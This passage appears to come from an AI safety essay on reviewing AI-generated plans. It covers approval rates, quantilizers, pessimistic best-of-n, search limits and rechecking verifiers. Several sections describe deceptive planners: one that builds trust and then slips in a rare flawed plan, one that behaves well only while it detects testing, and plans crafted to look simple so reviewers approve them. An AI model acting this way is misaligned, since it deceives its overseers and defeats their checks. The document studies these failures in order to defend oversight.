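Reviewers could generalize Christiano's advice to send back an unclear program by approving a plan only if they understand why it should work. In the original table of 1,000 plans, reviewers approved 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, and 12.9% of the approved plans were bad. If the new rule reduced the approval rates to 30% and 1%, 2.2% of the approved plans would be bad, but reviewers would also reject two thirds of the good plans they used to approve.

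This may be a good trade against a planner that makes honest mistakes. A planner that reasons about its reviewers would respond by writing bad plans that look simple, so the figure would not stay at 1%. Christiano accepts that someone could hide a trick in a program that obviously seems to run forever, but expects that another person could explain it. The rule therefore works best when it makes flaws harder to hide, rather than just reducing approvals, and when a capable critic also examines the plan.

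Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that understandable plans are not very useful, because if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. This is too strong for many tasks, since a person can follow a proof or a factory layout that they could never have devised. The objection is stronger when a plan's advantage comes from knowledge that reviewers lack. They must then reject the plan, trust it, or learn what the planner knows, and asking the planner to teach them gives it another chance to mislead them.

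### Which curve applies to which planner

Planners can submit bad plans for different reasons, and the existing measurements cover some of those reasons better than others.

A planner that is *indifferent to reviewers' errors* tries to do the task and submits a bad plan only by mistake. It may know exactly what its reviewers would miss, but it doesn't use that knowledge. If it submits one plan per task, its false-approval rate depends on how visible its mistakes are, which testers can measure directly. If a separate proxy ranks its candidates, the best-of-n curves apply, because the selection is still blind. The reply that better planners offer more good plans is strongest for this kind of planner. Gao and colleagues' result on policy size supports it, although the larger policy's gold reward still declined under heavy selection.

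For a planner *trained on approval*, the search happens during training, and the planner may learn persuasive habits without intending to deceive anyone. The closest evidence is the reinforcement-learning curves, which don't measure false approvals, and Wen and colleagues' false-approval rates, which cover only two points, before and after training. Both come from models that probably did little or no reasoning about their graders. If training produces a planner that aims at approval and can predict its reviewers, the change may be abrupt, and a curve from earlier in training would not predict it.

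A planner *seeking a hidden goal* wants approval only when it serves that goal. No overoptimization curve applies to it, because its error rate depends on its choices and not on the amount of search. It might submit excellent plans for years to earn trust. Suppose it submits a bad plan on one task in 10,000, when approval would help it most. A test on 300 random tasks would include no such task 97% of the time. Testers would correctly conclude that errors are rare, but the average error rate would not measure how harmful they are.

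The most useful evidence about this planner comes from experiments in which someone tries to get bad plans approved. Khan and colleagues did this by assigning advisers the wrong answer. Such an experiment measures f(n), how often reviewers approve deliberately deceptive plans from an adversary of a given ability, but it can't measure b(n), how often the planner will submit one.

Ordinary tests may not measure the error rate in real use, because a model that detects signs of a test can behave well until the test is over. Yudkowsky argues more broadly that an AI aware of its situation can choose outputs that mislead people about anything it has reason to hide, including how capable it is.

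## Setting a limit on search and rechecking reviewers

Even a curve that can't be extrapolated far can help set a limit on a planner's search. In the earlier example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, gold reward peaks at 147 candidates. Searching about a third or three times as many (50 or 440) lowers average quality by only 2%. But best-of-440 can multiply the probability of a rare hidden flaw by up to 440, compared with 50 for best-of-50, so stopping too early is safer than stopping too late.

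Several published methods set the limit more formally. They differ in how much someone has to know about the proxy's errors.

### Choosing at random from the top share

Quantilizers require no knowledge of those errors. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them as an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer ranks plans from a trusted base distribution by the proxy and picks one at random from a top share, such as the top 1%. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that relying on a top-1% quantilizer has at most 100 times the expected cost of relying on the base distribution.

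This holds because picking from the top 1% multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 100. Suppose one plan in a million does $50 million of damage that the proxy ignores, and the rest do none. Plans drawn from the base distribution do $50 of damage on average. The quantilizer picks the damaging plan at most once in 10,000 tasks, so its average damage is at most $5,000 per task. The proof requires only that harm is never negative.

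In practice, the planner can draw 1,000 plans and choose at random among the ten with the highest proxy scores. The cap of 100 still holds, because the planner has 1,000 chances to draw a given plan but then picks it at most one time in ten. Best-of-100 has the same cap, but the cap for best-of-n rises as candidates are added, while a quantilizer's does not.

The next table applies both methods to two earlier examples. In the normal example, proxy and gold reward have a correlation of 0.7. In the blind-spot example, two plans in 1,000 have a flaw that reviewers always miss, and the proxy ranks those plans highest.

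| Method | Largest multiplier | Bad submissions, normal example | Bad submissions, blind-spot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random plan | 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 9.4% | 2.0% |
| Top 10% | 10 | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 1.1% | 18% |
| Top 1% | 100 | 0.6% | 20% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 0.12% | 86% |

For a given cap on the multiplier, no method achieves a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer. When the proxy is good, though, the cap can make results worse. In the normal example, the top-1% quantilizer submits bad plans about five times as often as best-of-1,000. In the blind-spot example, the top-1% quantilizer avoids most of the damage that best-of-1,000 does, but a top-10% quantilizer does much better still. The guarantee doesn't determine which share to choose.

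Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that limiting the amount of optimization is probably not worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning. It also discusses limiting the planning horizon during training, which removes the incentive for elaborate multi-step schemes without hindering performance over shorter periods.

Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If two plans are harmful only in combination, and the planner quantilizes each separately, the combination can become 10,000 times as likely. A planner should also quantilize whole plans rather than individual steps, because choosing from the top 10% at each of 50 steps can multiply a plan's probability by 10⁵⁰.

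*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the proxy can *underrate* an action. Without that limit, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee, because the top share might leave out actions whose true value is enormous. The condition is reasonable for hidden harms, the usual concern in plan review.

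Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a conventional reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners on all three tasks. A top-1% quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the only task where the guarantee applied.

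A planner that resamples until reviewers approve has no share to set. Mukherjee and colleagues show that this method enforces no limit on how far the output may move from the base policy. It divides the probability of every approvable plan by the approval rate, a 7.4-fold increase when 13.5% of plans pass and a 1,000-fold increase when one in 1,000 does. Allowing at most ten attempts caps the increase at tenfold but leaves more tasks without an approved plan.

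### Using the size of the proxy's error

If someone knows roughly how large the proxy's errors are, the limit can depend on them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose an algorithm that aims for the distribution

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

Here π₀ is the base policy, r is the proxy reward, β sets how cautious the method is, and λ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Huang and colleagues call this approach pessimistic because it limits how much a high score can raise the probability of an output the base policy rarely produces.

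The algorithm first draws a batch of candidates to estimate λ. It then draws more, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one accepted. For example, if proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.005, then λ is 0.9. Plans scoring below 0.9 are never accepted, and the multiplier rises linearly from 0 at a score of 0.9 to 20 at 1. Drawing more candidates brings the result closer to this distribution but never raises the multiplier's cap of 20.

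The guarantee compares the algorithm's average true reward with that of any rival policy. It depends on ε, the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base policy's outputs, and C, the rival's average multiplier over its own outputs. C is 100 for a rival that picks at random from the truly best 1% of plans. With β near ε/√C, the algorithm falls short of the rival by at most a constant times ε√C. Every algorithm falls short by at least a quarter of ε√C in some cases, so none can do much better in general.

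Even at the best n, best-of-n has a weaker guarantee than the pessimistic algorithm. Cutting ε by a factor of 1,000 cuts the worst-case shortfall by a factor of about 1,000 for the pessimistic algorithm, but only about 100 for best-of-n. Beyond the best n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n grows like ε√n.

These guarantees can be too loose to use. With an ε of 0.05 and a C of 100, β is 0.005, as in the example, but ε√C is 0.5, half the reward scale. The cap of 20 still limits rare flaws, but it guarantees little about quality.

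On school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the pessimistic algorithm's accuracy did not decline. The developer still has to choose β, and the best value depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown. Huang and colleagues found β easier to tune than n because performance at a given β hardly depends on the number of candidates. They also note that best-of-n may be good enough in some cases if the developer can tune n well.

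### Finding the peak with labelled plans

With enough labelled plans, a tester can estimate the best n directly. Khalaf and colleagues do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores and replaces each proxy score with its rank u, between 0 and 1. If Q(u) is the average true reward at rank u, the average true reward under best-of-n stops changing with n when

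∫ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

HedgeTune solves this equation for n and rounds the answer. In the blind-spot example, the solution is 6.7, so the planner should draw seven candidates. It then submits a bad plan about 1.5% of the time.

Similarly, soft best-of-n, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, is set correctly when proxy rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the outputs it selects. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy altered to rank the top 5% in the wrong order. With about 50 candidates or more, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a second test, with trained proxies and a larger reward model as the source of true scores, tuning again found the peak in true reward. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was no search.

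The result is only as reliable as the labels in the upper tail. If none of the labelled plans in the blind-spot example had the always-missed flaw, the estimated curve would have no peak, and HedgeTune would set no limit on search. Labelling top-ranked plans, as described earlier, greatly reduces this risk.

The equation also holds at a low point of the curve, so a tester has to check that the solution is a peak. A single n for all tasks will be too high for some and too low for others.

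### Stopping without labels

The stopping rule Yano and colleagues derive from their tail-competition theory sets a separate limit for each task and needs no labels. It splits the scores into two clusters, treats the higher one as the correct answers, and stops when the number of candidates reaches the estimated n*. It considers stopping only after 32 candidates, and only if the lower cluster has the larger spread.

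With a budget of 8,192 candidates, the rule cut sampling by 21% to 32% for four reward models and changed overall accuracy by −0.1 to +0.7 percentage points. On problems where reward hacking occurred, it raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points. At smaller budgets, it sometimes lowered overall accuracy by up to 0.4 points because it stopped searches that would have kept improving.

The rule mislabels the clusters when incorrect answers score higher on average, which happened in 11.1% of cases. In 1.4% of all cases, the correct answers also had the larger spread, so the rule could stop a search that would have recovered with more candidates. Yano and colleagues could reduce this to 0.4% by requiring the two means to differ by at least one point, but the rule would then miss some searches it should stop.

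In nearly all the remaining cases, incorrect answers had both the higher mean and the larger spread. The rule then never stops the search, and accuracy falls toward zero. Yano and colleagues point out that this is no worse than ordinary best-of-n. It is still the most important case for plan review, because a planner's bad plans may be more persuasive than its good ones.

The rule can also miss a rare flaw. In the blind-spot example, 32 candidates would usually include only good plans and plans with noticeable flaws, so they would not reveal a third, much rarer group that scores above both.

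### A perfect checker that appears to fail

All these limits apply to a particular planner, proxy and set of tasks, so the reviewers' errors need to be measured again if the planner is trained further, the model, proxy or instructions change, or the tasks get harder. Comparing reviewers' verdicts with labels on fresh plans is the obvious test, but it can be badly misleading for a reviewer who checks only one part of a plan.

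Suppose a plan is good only if it is within budget and technically sound, and one reviewer checks budgets without error. A common score for a reviewer is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random good plan above a random bad one, with ties counting as half. The budget reviewer always ranks good plans above those that are over budget. It can't distinguish good plans from unsound ones that are within budget, so it gets half credit for those comparisons.

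Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, give the general formula. If w is the share of bad plans that pass the part being checked, then

AUC = (1 − w) · A_own + w · A_cross

A_own is the checker's score when the bad plans are ones it should catch, and A_cross is its score when the plans are bad for some other reason. A perfect checker has an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 1/2, so its AUC is 1 − w/2.

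| | Early planner | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans that are over budget | 60 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Bad plans that are within budget but unsound (w) | 40 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Budget reviewer's AUC | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Budget reviewer's false-approval rate | 40% | 96% |

The reviewer's AUC has fallen almost to chance because the planner has learned to stay within budget. Cieślak and Łubiński call this "on-policy audit collapse". On school mathematics, where the checker judged the answer's format, a perfect checker's AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.519 after the model was trained. On an engine-design task, it fell from 0.833 to 0.515.

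The 96% false-approval rate is correct, and a forecast of how many bad plans this reviewer will now approve should use it. But the rate doesn't mean the reviewer has become worse at checking budgets. An organization that dropped the budget check because of it would have no protection if a later planner started to overspend.

The same AUC can also favour a worse checker. On the engine task, a trained checker was slightly worse than a perfect one at catching its own kind of failure (0.966 compared with 1), but it had picked up a little information about the other requirement (0.519 compared with 0.5). By the formula, the trained checker has the higher AUC when w exceeds 0.64. At the observed w of 0.97, it scored 0.532 and the perfect checker scored 0.515.

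### Keeping known failures

Acting on a misleading score can make a good checker bad. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with AI-generated designs for processing heart signals, which had to meet limits on speed and memory. They started with checkers that recognized violations perfectly, then retrained them on new outputs from an improved generator. The next table shows how well the retrained checkers recognized violations in the original generators' outputs, for two generators and two kinds of checker.

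| Retrained on | Neural networks | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh outputs, labelled by overall success | 0.88 and 0.91 | 0.57 and 0.52 |
| Fresh outputs, labelled by whether they met the limits | 0.999 and 0.994 | 0.77 and 1.00 |
| The same, plus an equal number of the original generator's outputs | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |

Labelling by overall success harmed the checkers most, because it trained them to judge success instead of whether outputs broke the limits. Even correct labels were sometimes not enough, because the improved generators produced few violations for the checkers to learn from. Mixing in old outputs, which contained many violations, prevented the harm. When the researchers used the checkers trained on overall success to screen best-of-16 selection, violations rose by 1 to 6 percentage points.

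In a separate test on emotions in text, the checker's score depended on which old examples the researchers restored. With only eight failures of the relevant kind, it scored 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised this to 0.550, while adding 80 relevant failures raised it to 0.606. All the checkers in these experiments were small models, so the size of the effect may differ for large language models and for people. Human reviewers who haven't seen an over-budget plan in months might also stop looking for one.

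The remedy is to keep labelled bad plans from earlier planners, sorted by type of flaw, and to test each reviewer on the flaws it is supposed to catch. Relying on fresh plans alone takes more work as the planner improves. To find 50 over-budget plans, a tester would need to examine about 83 bad plans from the early planner in the example and 1,250 from the trained one.

A recheck needs two sets of plans, because old failures can't reveal new kinds of flaw. The old failures show whether reviewers can still catch the flaws they used to catch. Fresh plans, selected with the full amount of search and labelled by an independent audit, show which flawed plans reviewers now approve. If the error rate on fresh plans has risen while the catch rate on old failures is unchanged, the planner's mistakes have probably changed, and the limit on search may need to come down.

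### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantilizer's guarantee is relative to its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected any particular apple. But this works only if most of the heap is sound, and the paper leaves open where a trusted base distribution would come from.

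One candidate is the distribution of plans that people would write. Nobody has enough human plans to sample from directly, so a model would have to imitate them, and, as noted earlier, it might write plans that people never would.

If the planner itself supplies the base distribution, the quantilizer's guarantee may not rule out any errors. If one in 100 of the planner's ordinary plans has a hidden flaw, the guarantee for a top-1% quantilizer allows a hidden flaw in every submission. A planner that reasons about its reviewers could easily produce flawed plans that often. As with best-of-100, confirming that the selected-error probability is below 1% would take an audit of about 30,000 random plans that finds no flaws, and the planner may behave differently during the audit.

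The pessimistic algorithm has the same weakness, because it measures the proxy's error, ε, on the base policy's outputs. If those outputs already include many persuasive bad plans, ε is large and the guarantee is weak. If the planner hides such plans during testing, the measured ε is too low.

Retraining weakens the guarantee further. If developers train the planner on the plans that a top-1% quantilizer selects, then quantilize the new planner's output in the same way, each round can multiply a flaw's probability by up to 100. After three rounds, the flaw can be up to a million times as likely as it was under the original distribution.

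Developers could instead keep an older, well-tested model as the source of plans and use the stronger planner only to rank them. The cap of 100 would then hold even if the stronger planner tried to get bad plans approved, because it could choose only among the older model's plans. But the cap applies to excellent plans too. If the older model writes an excellent plan once in a million attempts, the quantilizer will submit one at most once in 10,000 tasks.
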